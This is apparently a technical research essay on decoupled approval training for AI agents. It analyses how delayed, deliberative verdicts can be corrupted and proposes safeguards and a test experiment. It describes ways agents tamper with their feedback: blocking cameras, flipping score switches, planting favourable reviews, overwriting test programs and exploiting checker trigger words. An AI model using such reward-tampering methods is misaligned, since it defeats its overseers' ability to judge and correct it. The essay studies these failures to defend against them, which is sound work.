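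None of these experiments tests decoupling, because the approver always judges the action that the agent carries out, as in ordinary approval training. The cheating in them takes at least two steps, such as blocking the camera and then pushing in a second box, so myopic optimization is enough to remove the incentive for it. The agent still has an incentive to influence the verdict on its current action, which is the incentive decoupling is meant to remove.

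### When approval depends on outcomes

One of the *MONA* experiments is directly relevant to approvers that work out what would happen next. The researchers gave a loan summary to a separate copy of the language model, which stayed fixed during training, and had it decide on the loan. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. *MONA* describes this as "conceptually related to decoupled approval" because the agent can no longer cooperate with its own later self.

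The agent began cheating again by learning to write summaries whose tone led the unchanging model to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. Drawing the query separately from the executed action would not have prevented this, because the summary being judged carried the hidden message. A simulated deliberation that works through a proposal's consequences and scores the result could fail the same way, even with its inputs sealed.

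The quality of the overseer's judgment also affected the other results. Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why a myopic agent wouldn't also write trivial tests if they got the same reward as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the rating model was told to check only for correctness but probably also slightly favored thorough tests. MONA removed the extra reward for trivial tests, but Lindner thought the rater's preference was the main reason the agent didn't write them. He said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Decoupled approval likewise needs an approver that prefers honest work.

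*MONA* also added varying amounts of random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox. Agents with noisier approval needed credit from more future steps to do the task well, and the more steps they got credit from, the more likely they were to block the camera. Some noise was tolerable, but agents with very noisy approval cheated more than agents with no approval.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tested learned approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. The agent cheats by blocking a camera with a box, which it has little chance of doing if it can barely push one, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

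### The experiment that is missing

None of the experiments above combines decoupling with an approver that deliberates. *MONA* suggests slow approvers but does not test them. A search of one preprint archive found no other follow-up to *MONA* and no test of decoupled approval on language models. The search did not cover slow or reasoning approvers, so tests of those may exist.

The following small experiment, which is not taken from any published paper, could fill the gap. A language model receives a short program with a bug and may make one edit. It can either fix the bug or flip a switch in a settings file that adds ten points to the next verdict. Since a single edit is enough to tamper, myopic optimization gives no protection. Flipping the switch also leaves the bug in place, so an accurate approver will give that edit a lower verdict. Half the runs use decoupled approval and half use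 ordinary approval. The settings file resets after every step.

The approver is a second language model. In half the runs of each kind it answers immediately, and in the other half it first writes about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. It always works from a copy of the program saved before the edit, so the deliberation is sealed. Training waits for each verdict, so the extra time spent reasoning doesn't affect the comparison.

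The earlier experiments suggest two precautions. The approver should rate only whether an edit fixes the bug, because in Seek-Avoid an approver that disapproved of tampering left none for decoupling to prevent. An approver that reasons at length may notice the switch anyway, so the researchers should separately record its verdicts on edits that flip it. The agent should also start out flipping the switch in about half its attempts, because otherwise a low rate of tampering might mean only that it never tried to tamper.

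If the approver scores a fix 1 and a flipped switch 0, the scores match those in the two-action example. In that example, when both actions are equally likely, the drift away from tampering reaches three times the accumulated noise after about 2,000 verdicts. A language model is far more complicated than that policy, so 10,000 verdicts per run would be safer. Five runs for each of the four combinations make 20 runs, and the ten with a deliberating approver would need about a billion tokens of reasoning.

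If the 2020 result carries over, then with either approver, agents in the ordinary runs will learn to flip the switch and agents in the decoupled runs will learn to fix the bug. If the decoupled runs fail only when the approver deliberates, its recorded verdicts will show whether its reasoning led it to favor the switch. Further runs could let the approver inspect the live program while it deliberates. Comparing these with the sealed runs would show how much protection decoupling loses when the executed edit can change what the approver reads.

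## When the verdict comes long after the action

In the formal model of Uesato and colleagues, only one executed action comes between a query and its verdict. If the personal assistant acts once a minute and its approver deliberates for a week, the assistant carries out 10,080 actions, any of which could tamper with the verdict before the learner reads it.

### The longer timeline

Suppose that a deliberation lasts T steps. A query then goes through these stages:

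1. The world is in state s. The agent independently draws an action to execute and a query k from its current policy.
2. The approver begins to deliberate about k.
3. The agent executes the action it drew and goes on acting for T steps in all, submitting a new query at each step.
4. The world is now in state z. The learner receives the verdict c(z, k, δ(s, k)). If corruption is additive and query-independent, this equals δ(s, k) + c(z).
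5. The learner uses the verdict to update the policy, which verdicts on earlier queries have changed in the meantime.

When T is 1, this is the original timeline and z is the state s′ that follows the executed action. When T is 50, about fifty queries have no verdict yet at any moment, and one permanent act of tampering distorts all of their verdicts.

In the original proof, the corruption cancels because the agent draws the query separately from the one action it executes. Now z depends on T executed actions, so the proof needs a stronger condition. Given the history when the agent samples the query, the query must be independent of everything the agent executes until the learner reads the verdict. The history contains the current state and all earlier states, actions, queries and verdicts, but not the newly drawn query or action. Uesato and colleagues don't state this condition, but it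 follows from their definitions, and their proofs for Q-learning already treat the history this way.

If the condition holds and the delay is fixed, the old argument still works:

E[c(z) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c(z)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

Here π must be the policy that sampled the query, but the executed actions may depend on one another in any way. Raising every verdict by ten points therefore has no average effect on the update, whether it takes a week-long scheme or one press of a button.

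This argument can fail when deliberations are long, because the time a deliberation takes may depend on the query, the policy may change before the verdict arrives, and the agent may act on a query that is still pending.

### Queries that take longer to judge

Some queries need more thought than others. Suppose that at each step there is a 2% chance that something permanently adds 10 to every verdict the learner reads from then on. At any given moment this distortion is the same for all queries, as the 2020 proof requires. But a query that takes T steps to judge has a chance of 1 − 0.98ᵀ of meeting it, so its verdict rises on average by

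10 × (1 − 0.98ᵀ)

This is about 0.96 for a query that takes 5 steps and about 6.4 for one that takes 50. If the correct verdict is 1 for the quick query and 0 for the slow one, the learner reads 1.96 and 6.4 on average, and training favors the worse action. Drawing the query separately doesn't help, because the query determines when the learner reads the verdict, and therefore how much time there is for the distortion to occur.

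This derivation is not in the 2020 paper, though it uses only the paper's definitions. It implies that training would favor actions that are hard to judge, such as long or convoluted proposals. The agent need not tamper for this to happen, since a hardware fault that raises verdicts has the same effect. A distortion that lowers verdicts would instead favor actions the approver can judge quickly.

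The bias lasts only until the distortion occurs, which takes 50 steps on average. After that, every verdict is 10 too high, so no query has an advantage over the others. The problem is worst when someone keeps repairing the damage, or when the environment resets after each episode, because the bias returns each time.

Releasing all verdicts after the same fixed time removes this effect. If the learner reads every verdict exactly 50 steps after the query, all of them rise by 6.4 on average, and the increase cancels. A verdict that is ready after 5 steps must then be stored for another 45. Pushing the offset block in a REALab register corrupts only the number currently stored there, so a quick verdict kept in the register for those 45 steps would be exposed to pushes for much longer than a slow one. The deliberating program should therefore store its verdict internally and write it to the register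 only at the release time.

Some deliberations will still be unfinished at the release time. Discarding them brings back the bias in another form, because in a policy gradient a discarded query has the same effect on the policy as a verdict of 0. Suppose the approver always finishes judging one action in time and never finishes judging another. Even if the first action's true verdict is −5, the average distortion of 6.4 raises its average verdict to 1.4, so it looks better than the second action, which is in effect scored 0.

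Designers of training systems for language models have met a similar problem. In these increasingly asynchronous systems, some machines generate responses while another updates the policy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems that discard late responses from its analysis because they can favor short responses. With a deliberating approver, it would be safer to ask for its best current verdict when the time runs out than to discard late verdicts. That verdict may be less accurate, but the agent can't benefit from a distortion by asking about actions that take long to judge.

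A delay can also mislead the learner when nobody tampers. Researchers have studied this in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) explains that the best option can look worse for a while if its rewards take longer to arrive than those of the other options. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) considers delays that depend on the reward itself. If rewards of 0 arrive sooner than rewards of 1, the rewards seen so far are too low on average. An approver might similarly reject bad proposals within an hour but approve good ones only after a week of checking, so the learner would see only rejections during the first week. A fixed release time prevents this too.

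Measurements from *DORA* (2026), an asynchronous training system for language models, show that late results can differ systematically from early ones. Responses that finished after a policy update had a median length of 1,495 tokens, 47% more than the 1,015 tokens of those that finished before it. They were also correct slightly less often (55.6% against 58.9%). Nearly all of this accuracy gap disappeared when problems of similar difficulty were compared, because the late responses came more often from hard problems. Slower deliberations would probably also concern harder queries.

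### Queries from an outdated policy

Even with a fixed release time, the policy changes while the approver deliberates, so a query that was typical under the old policy may be rare under the new one. This breaks the proof without violating the independence condition. The proof relies on the average score being zero, which holds only if the score is computed under the same policy that sampled the query.

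The two-action example, in which x1 is the tampering action, shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability of x1 when the agent samples the query, and p′ its probability when the verdict arrives. The learner computes the score from the current policy, so the score is 1 − p′ for x1 and −p′ for x0. If every verdict is too high by c, the average push from this offset toward x1 is

c × [p(1 − p′) − (1 − p)p′] = c(p − p′)

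Without a delay, p and p′ are equal and the push is zero. Now suppose c is 10 and the policy has learned to avoid x1, whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. The offset then pushes the policy toward x1 by 3, while the true verdicts, 1 for x0 and 0 for x1, push it away by only 0.1.

The learner can correct this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the query's new probability to its old one. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for x1 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for x0.

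| Query | Old probability | Current score | New/old ratio | Push from the offset, unweighted | Push from the offset, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +4.0 | +1.6 |
| **x0** | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| **Total** | | | | **+3.0** | **0** |

With the weighting, the true verdicts push the policy away from x1 by 0.16, as they would if the agent had sampled the query from its current policy. The cancellation holds for any numbers, because the old probability in the ratio cancels the old probability with which the agent sampled the query. This leaves the average score of the current policy, which is always zero.

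The 2020 paper also doesn't include this application to delayed verdicts, but the effect of a constant offset on outdated data is known. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for language models. Subtracting a positive constant from every reward pushes the current policy away from the one that generated the data, and adding one pulls it closer. A tampering bonus is added to the verdict, so it pulls the policy back toward an earlier version of itself.

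The bonus resists movement in either direction, so it doesn't favor tampering as such. It would hold back a policy moving toward x1, but it also makes it harder for a policy that has begun to abandon tampering to continue doing so, and a larger bonus has a stronger effect. A distortion that lowers verdicts has the opposite effect and pushes the policy further in whatever direction it has already moved, even if that movement was only noise. Le Roux and colleagues describe how negative rewards on outdated data can drive the probability of a response toward zero without limit, until the model's behavior degenerates.

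The ratio requires an accurate record of the old probability. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) recommends storing this probability with each sample, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model may assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. A learner that recomputed the probability a week later might not get the value the agent had used. The learner also needs the old state s to compute the query's new probability in that state.

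The correction becomes harder to use when the query is a long text, because the ratio for the text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole text is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and a single verdict can dominate training. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, point out that the variance of such ratios typically grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also prove that, for a broad class of updates on outdated data, the best policy remains stable only if the updates are weighted by such ratios, unless training also penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy.

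A common compromise is to cap the ratio. In the two-action example, a cap of 1 leaves the ratio for x1 at 0.4 but lowers the ratio for x0 from 1.6 to 1. The offset then pushes the policy toward x1 by 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, which is much less than 3 but still six times the push of 0.1 from the true verdicts. He and colleagues find the same tradeoff in ordinary asynchronous training, where capping keeps the updates from becoming too large but introduces a bias that longer delays can increase. Scores in their setting lie within a known range, but when an agent can tamper, the bias also multiplies the corruption, which may have no known limit.

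Two other remedies avoid the ratio for this purpose. The learner could compute the score from the old policy, which makes the average push from the offset exactly zero. But the update then improves the old policy, not necessarily the current one, and the learner has to keep a copy of every policy with pending queries. Alternatively, the agent could submit two or more queries from the same state, and the learner could read their verdicts at the same moment and subtract the average of the others from each. The method that He and colleagues study already compares groups of responses in this way, although they don't consider tampering. If the distortion adds 10 to every verdict in a group, the differences between verdicts stay the same, however the policy has changed. This remedy needs at least two deliberations per state and requires the distortion to be exactly the same for every query in the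 group.

### Agents that act on a pending query

The agent draws its query independently of the action it executes at that step, but its later actions can depend on the query if the agent remembers it or can observe it in the world, as in REALab, where the query sits in a register. Kumar and colleagues have the approver compute its verdict before the simulated world moves on, so the agent can't act on the query before the verdict exists. If the approver took 50 steps, the query could remain in view the whole time.

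Suppose that an assistant asks whether to recommend a game. A language model that has the question in its context may become more likely to recommend the game while it waits for an answer. In the two-action example, let the last action before the learner reads the verdict be a copy of the pending query with probability q, and otherwise a fresh draw from the policy. The average verdicts are then

query x0: 1 + 10(1 − q)p

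query x1: 10q + 10(1 − q)p

The verdict on x1 is higher than the verdict on x0 by 10q − 1. When q is 0, as in the decoupled case, the verdict on x0 is higher by 1. When q is 1, the agent always does what it asked about, and the verdict on x1 is higher by 9, as in ordinary approval training. Training favors tampering once q exceeds 10%, so even a weak tendency for the agent to take actions it has asked about is enough.

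Myopic optimization does not directly reinforce this tendency, since the verdict on a query adjusts only the probability of that query in the state where the agent asked it. But earlier training may have already produced the tendency. To prevent it from having an effect, designers could sample the query from a separate copy of the policy and keep the query out of the acting agent's memory and observations. This is harder with an open deliberation, because if the deliberators ask the user how she would feel about a particular game, the assistant may overhear the question.

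### Correlation through the changing policy

A query and an executed action can become correlated even if neither affects the other. Uesato and colleagues discovered this when they removed the importance weighting from DA-QL, their Q-learning algorithm. They describe the problem in Appendix D of their paper, using the two-action example with no delay.

At every step, the average verdict on x0 is 1 higher than the average verdict on x1, given the policy at that step. Yet without the weighting, the learned estimate for x1 stayed above the estimate for x0 at almost every step, because each estimate combines verdicts from many steps with different policies. When the policy favors x1, the agent is likely both to ask about x1 and to execute it, so most verdicts on x1 include the bonus. When the policy favors x0, the agent is likely to do both with x0, so most verdicts on x0 lack the bonus. The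 policy is a confounder, a common cause of which action the agent asks about and which it executes.

A calculation that is not in the appendix shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent spends half its time following a policy that chooses x1 with probability 0.9, and the other half following one that chooses it with probability 0.1.

| | Average verdict on x0 | Average verdict on x1 |
|---|---|---|
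| **Policy favors x1** | 10 | 9 |
| **Policy favors x0** | 2 | 1 |
| **All verdicts together** | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| **Each policy weighted equally** | 6 | 5 |

The verdict on x0 is 1 higher than the verdict on x1 under either policy. But nine tenths of the verdicts on x0 come from the period when they average 2, while nine tenths of the verdicts on x1 come from the period when they average 9. Pooling all the verdicts makes x1 look better by 5.4. Dividing each update by the probability of its query gives both periods equal weight and restores the difference of 1.

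The experiment also showed how the unweighted algorithm gets stuck. The estimate for x0 rose slowly until it overtook the estimate for x1, and the agent began to execute x0. The bonus then disappeared, and the next verdicts on x0 were so low that its estimate dropped sharply and the agent went back to x1.

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. They measured how often the estimates favored x0 for more than 80% of the run:

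| Algorithm | Runs that favored x0 more than 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without importance weighting | 15% |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 0% |

What the unweighted algorithm learned depended on its starting estimates. When the researchers started it with a lower estimate for x1 than for x0, so that tampering was rare at first, it often learned the right action. Ordinary approval training learned to tamper right away from the same start. DA-PG, the policy-gradient algorithm, favored x0 in 95% of its runs. Uesato and colleagues attributed its failures to very unfavorable starting points from which the agent hardly explored.

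*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a related failure of myopic training. An agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting raises its reward in the current round but lowers it in the next. An agent trained only on the current reward should always defect, but Q-learning agents sometimes learned to cooperate. The cause may be similar to the one in Appendix D, since an agent that has been cooperating mostly experiences cooperation in rounds that its past cooperation has improved.

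Krueger and colleagues suggest rotating several learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't stay to benefit from its earlier actions. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of content recommendation. In both studies, the way the learner combined its experience led the agent to learn behavior that the feedback rule gave it no reason to adopt.

A long delay makes this kind of correlation harder to track, because verdicts from many different policies arrive together. DA-QL's weighting can still handle it if the learner divides by the query's probability when the agent sampled it. The average correction to each estimate is then the same multiple of δ(s, k) + c(z) minus the current estimate, and the average of c(z) is the same for every query. This follows from the published update rule, but the published convergence proof covers only verdicts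 that arrive at the next step.

### What sealing the deliberation fixes

If the deliberation is sealed, nothing the agent does during the next T steps can change the true verdict δ(s, k). If it is unsealed, the deliberators might consult the world at any of those steps, and their verdict would then depend on later states as well as on s and k. The equations above assume that the verdict depends only on s and k, so they apply to an unsealed deliberation only if what the deliberators learn from the world leaves the verdict unchanged.

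The seal doesn't protect the physical machine. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering with the process that computes feedback is equivalent to changing its output if the agent receives the same number. Damaging the computer during a deliberation therefore counts as corrupting the verdict, and a week-long deliberation gives the agent 10,080 chances to do it. Such damage is also unlikely to shift every verdict by the same amount. Losing an hour of argument might reverse one verdict and leave another unchanged, so the distortion could depend on the query.

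Physical isolation helps, and Kumar and colleagues note that researchers who train robots often keep the machines that calculate rewards out of the robot's reach. A sealed deliberation is well suited to this because it needs nothing from outside once it has started. If the program is deterministic, the designers can also check the verdict by running the program again on another computer from the same inputs. They can't do this with an open deliberation because the world has changed in the meantime. They could then throw away any verdict that fails to match. Unlike discarding slow deliberations, this makes the average update smaller without changing its direction, as long as every query is equally likely to lose its verdict.

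However well the designers isolate the computer, its verdict must still reach the learner. This happens in state z, after T steps in which the agent may have altered the connection or the place where the learner stores the verdict. Corruption at this point cancels under the conditions already described if it is additive and doesn't depend on the query. Isolation also doesn't address variable deliberation times, outdated queries or an agent that remembers what it asked, and it doesn't guarantee a sound starting record.

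### Why the agent can't simply wait

All the problems of delay would disappear if the agent did nothing between each query and its verdict. The policy would stay the same during that time, and a slow deliberation would be no more exposed to the agent's influence than a quick one. But this is the human-in-the-loop procedure again, and even a short training run of 10,000 verdicts would take about 14 months if each deliberation lasted an hour, or about 190 years if each lasted a week.

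Running deliberations in parallel reduces the wait. The agent could act under a fixed policy, collect 100 queries and then stop until the approver had judged them all. At an hour per deliberation, 100 such batches would take about 100 hours, plus the time the agent spends acting. The learner could use all the verdicts in a batch in one update, while the policy was still the one that produced the queries. This resembles the slow approval that *MONA* proposes for offline training, in which the agent learns from data collected earlier.

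Batches work best in a simulation that the designers can pause. An assistant that serves real users can't stop for an hour after every hundred actions, and its users and their surroundings keep changing while it waits. Kumar and colleagues expect realistic uses of offline training to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which gives the agent new opportunities to influence its feedback between batches. Companies that train language models also have a financial reason not to pause. A paper by He and colleagues explains that asynchronous systems became popular because they keep expensive hardware busy, and a week-long deliberation would leave the agent's share of that hardware idle for nearly the whole week.

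## Which distortions of a verdict cancel out and which do not

A verdict's value may be wrong even if it arrives on time and the learner weights it correctly. Whether the error misdirects training depends more on how it varies across queries than on its size. By Proposition 7, adding a million points to every query's verdict has no effect on the average update, but adding ten points to only one query's verdict can reverse what the agent learns. The calculations below use the definitions in Uesato and colleagues' 2020 paper but do not appear there, since its proofs cover only a bonus that is the same for all queries.

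### Errors that treat every query alike

Suppose the learner receives mδ(s, k) + b instead of δ(s, k). The multiplier m and the offset b can be random, and can depend on what the agent executed, as long as they are independent of the query. The average update is then

E[(mδ(s, k) + b) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[m] × E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is the average score, which is zero. This leaves the true average update multiplied by the average of m. Proposition 7 is the case where m is always 1.

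For example, if power cuts end 30% of deliberations early and the program returns 0 for those, then m is 0 for them and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.7. The agent learns in the right direction at 70% of the normal speed. Returning a different constant would not change the average update, but it could add a lot of noise. In the two-action example without tampering, when both actions are equally likely, the drift toward x0 matches the accumulated noise after one verdict. If half the deliberations are cut short, this takes about 3 verdicts when the program returns 0 and about 800 when it returns 10.

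The distortion from interruptions cancels out only if they are random. A deadline does not interrupt at random, because it mostly cuts off the queries that take longest to judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for language models trained with an automatic checker, which gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. The average verdict is then 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.9 for a right one. The difference, 0.7, which they call J, corresponds to the average of m. They predict that training improves the policy when J is positive, has no systematic effect when J is zero, and worsens the policy when J is negative. They saw the same turning point when they trained a language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results.

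They conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided J is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that this holds only within limits. One model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions reached 72% on a set of math problems, compared with 76% without flips. Another model collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

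Many training methods also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Errors weaken the signal from the verdicts but not this penalty, so the policy settles closer to the reference, and more training may not correct this. If the training budget is fixed, the slower learning caused by errors also leads to a worse final policy, which matters when each verdict takes a long deliberation.

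If the average of m is negative, training moves the policy in the wrong direction. This average can depend on the policy, because the executed action can affect m. Suppose that executing x1 reverses the approver's scale, so that it rates x0 at 0 instead of 1 and x1 at 1 instead of 0. Then m = −1 and b = 1 for both queries. If the agent executes x1 with probability p, the average of m is 1 − 2p, so training moves away from x1 when p is below one half and toward it when p is above one half. A multiplier that can turn negative therefore makes the result depend on the starting policy, whereas an offset can depend on the executed action without causing this harm.

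### States that share parameters

The average of m can also differ between states. If the learner keeps separate parameters for each state, the only effect is that it learns faster in some states than in others. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so states where it learns more slowly have less influence over the others.

Suppose an assistant can either act at once or ask the user first. It faces small purchases and medical decisions equally often, and its network hasn't yet learned to treat them differently. Acting at once is better by 1 point for purchases, and asking first is better by 2 points for medical decisions. With correct verdicts, the assistant learns to ask first in both cases. Now suppose the medical deliberations are longer and crashes end 60% of them, regardless of the query. The influence of the medical decisions falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, which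 is less than the 1 point from purchases, so the assistant learns to act at once in both cases.

The crashes are harmless within each state, but together they change the policy's direction. An additive offset cannot do this because it averages to zero in every state. If the designers record what fraction of deliberations finish in each kind of state, they can correct the balance by dividing the updates there by that fraction. Gupta and Joshi describe similar corrections for checkers with known error rates, and note that dividing by a small J makes the updates noisy.

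### When a harmless offset still traps the learner

A correct average update doesn't guarantee that every training run ends well. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The learner subtracted a constant baseline of −1 from every reward, which amounts to adding a bonus of 1 to both actions and leaves the average update unchanged.

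With the bonus, the rewards are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so whichever action the learner tries becomes more likely, even if it is the worse one. A few unlucky draws at the start can make the learner try the worse action so often that it never recovers. Chung and colleagues call this behavior committal. They ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the trials ended on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest.

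These trials used natural policy gradients, which take very large steps when a rare action comes up. Chung and colleagues prove a more favorable result for ordinary policy gradients, which include DA-PG. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's expected reward can ensure that natural policy gradients reach the best policy, and suggests that preventing committal behavior may matter more than reducing noise. But with a deliberating approver, the learner would have to estimate the expected verdict from few examples, and the estimate would lag behind a new tampering bonus.

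### Actions that raise their own verdicts

Some errors depend on the query. Uesato and colleagues concede that self-aggrandizing actions break their assumption. Suppose that an assistant recommends a game and the user gets hooked on it. The user now thinks more highly of recommending that game, but his opinion of other actions stays the same. In the two-action example, let executing x1 add 10 points to verdicts on x1 and nothing to verdicts on x0:

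| | x0 executed (probability 1 − p) | x1 executed (probability p) | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query x0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Query x1** | 0 | 10 | 10p |

The average verdict on x1 is higher once p exceeds 0.1. With the same one-parameter policy as before, the average update is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.1 and positive when it is above. Training therefore tends to eliminate x1 if the agent starts out executing it 5% of the time, and tends to make it the only action the agent takes if the starting rate is 20%. The policy could in principle stay at exactly p = 0.1, but any small change would move p toward 0 or 1.

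More generally, the threshold is the true difference in approval divided by the bonus. A bonus of 1,000 points would lower it to 0.001, while a bonus smaller than the true difference could never make x1 win. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling might still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, and the threshold quantifies how rare they must be.

Decoupling still helps here. In ordinary approval training, the agent receives 10 every time it executes x1, so training favors x1 from any starting point. With decoupling, it receives the 10 only if it executes x1 and asks about x1 on the same step. If it chooses x1 1% of the time, this happens once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 100.

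A single such coincidence can still carry p past the threshold. If p is 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, a verdict of 10 on x1 raises p to about 0.12, which is past it. There is roughly a 10% chance that this happens before p has drifted too low for one coincidence to be enough. Smaller steps, or updates averaged over many verdicts, make this less likely.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

A threshold of this kind also appears in Christiano's replies to a reader of his 2014 proposal. He conceded that Arthur might hack Hugh if Arthur already thought it was likely enough to do so. In his example, Hugh and a hacked Hugh each rate two actions, hacking and doing nothing. Arthur averages the two ratings of each action, weighted by p, its estimate of the probability that it will hack.

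With the numbers in the table, doing nothing has an expected rating of 1 and hacking has an expected rating of 10p, so Arthur hacks if its estimate of p is above 0.1 and does nothing if it is below. Either estimate tends to be self-fulfilling, and Christiano found it hard to say which one a real agent would settle on.

In decoupled approval, p is how often the agent actually executes the action, not what it believes about itself. The starting policy and chance early in training therefore determine the outcome. This makes the prophecy easier to prevent, because designers can measure p and keep it low before training begins. But a low average across states isn't enough if the action is common in a few of them.

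Christiano expected more protection from two other measures: making each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. A sealed deliberation comes close to the second measure because its starting record predates the executed action.

Experiments on language models without decoupling also show that the starting policy matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly correct calculations, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on the advantage the word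 gave multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. Decoupling would not have prevented this, because the word was part of the answer being judged.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of models that could overwrite the program that tested their code. Two of eight models learned to do so, and their real performance stalled. The researchers then trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. These groups are too small to show that the examples made cheating more common, but the cheating did more damage. In another study, models tried to cheat, failed, gave up, and later succeeded, most readily when they could earn little reward honestly. This fits the formula for the threshold, which is low when the honest action earns little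 more than the dishonest one.

### When an innocent action favors another

Keeping x1 rare does not help if a different action supplies the bonus. Suppose the assistant opens the user's news feed half the time, which is reasonable, and the feed carries advertisements for the game that raise the verdict on recommending it (x1) by 10 points. The average verdict on x1 is then 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 1 for x0, so training favors x1 even if the agent has never executed it.

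How far x1 gains depends on where the assistant opens the feed. If it opens the feed in other states while the deliberation is running, training on the choice between x0 and x1 doesn't make it do so less often, and it ends up always choosing x1. If opening the feed is an alternative to x0 and x1 in the same state, x1 gradually replaces it and the bonus shrinks. In this second case, if opening the feed is also worth 1, x1 keeps gaining until the assistant opens the feed only 10% of the time.

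In the second case, decoupling causes the problem. An agent trained on ordinary approval asks about x1 only when it executes x1, so it isn't opening the feed on that step and the verdict is correctly 0. The decoupled agent asks about x1 while executing another action, and credits x1 with that action's effects.

A single formula covers all of these additive cases. Let B(a, k) be the average amount that executing action a adds to the verdict on query k. The average verdict on k is then

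decoupled: δ(s, k) + Σ π(a | s) B(a, k)

ordinary: δ(s, k) + B(k, k)

where the sum runs over all actions a. Ordinary approval training is affected only by what an action does to its own verdict. Decoupled training is affected by what the whole policy does to each verdict, and it ranks two queries correctly as long as the difference between their sums is too small to outweigh the true difference in approval. If B(a, k) is the same for every k, the sums are equal and the distortion cancels.

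B can be negative even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the assistant books a flight that the user needs, and an open deliberation then considers the query "book the flight". The deliberators check the calendar, see that the user already has a ticket, and conclude that booking another would waste money. Their verdict is −1, whereas it would have been 1 without the booking. If the alternative is worth 0 and the assistant books the flight with probability q, the average verdict on booking is 1 − 2q. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward booking the flight half the time, although it should always do so.

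### Why deliberation makes this more likely

The effect of a button that adds ten points to a register doesn't depend on the query. When the approver deliberates, the executed action has many more ways to affect one verdict and not another, because the approver looks for evidence and arguments about the particular query. To judge whether to recommend a game, deliberators might read reviews of it and talk to people who play it. If the assistant has posted a glowing review of the game, that review affects the verdict on recommending it but not the verdict on paying a bill.

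The more an approver reads, the more likely it is to see evidence the agent has altered. If the agent's actions have changed 1% of the relevant pages, an approver that reads 5 pages chosen at random has about a 5% chance of seeing a changed one, while an approver that reads 200 has about an 87% chance. But a single page usually matters less among 200 than among 5. Whether longer research worsens the distortion therefore depends on how the deliberators use the evidence. One changed page makes little difference if they weigh all the evidence together, but it may settle the verdict if they are looking for one decisive fact.

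Sealing the inputs removes this route. Interference with the computer or the returning verdict is still possible, but it can single out a query only if the agent can get information about which query the verdict belongs to, or if the interference happens to disrupt some deliberations more than others. Designers can make deliberate targeting harder by storing verdicts under random labels and keeping the list that matches labels to queries out of the agent's reach.

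Another option is to have several deliberations check each other. If each of nine deliberations had an independent 20% chance of being misled, a majority would be misled only about 2% of the time. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, nine leading language models used as judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Nine simulated copies of the same user who all read the same false review might do no better than one. Cross-checking would work best if the deliberators used different sources. Gupta and Joshi found two studies of methods that allow for correlated errors when combining judges. The results were mixed, and neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

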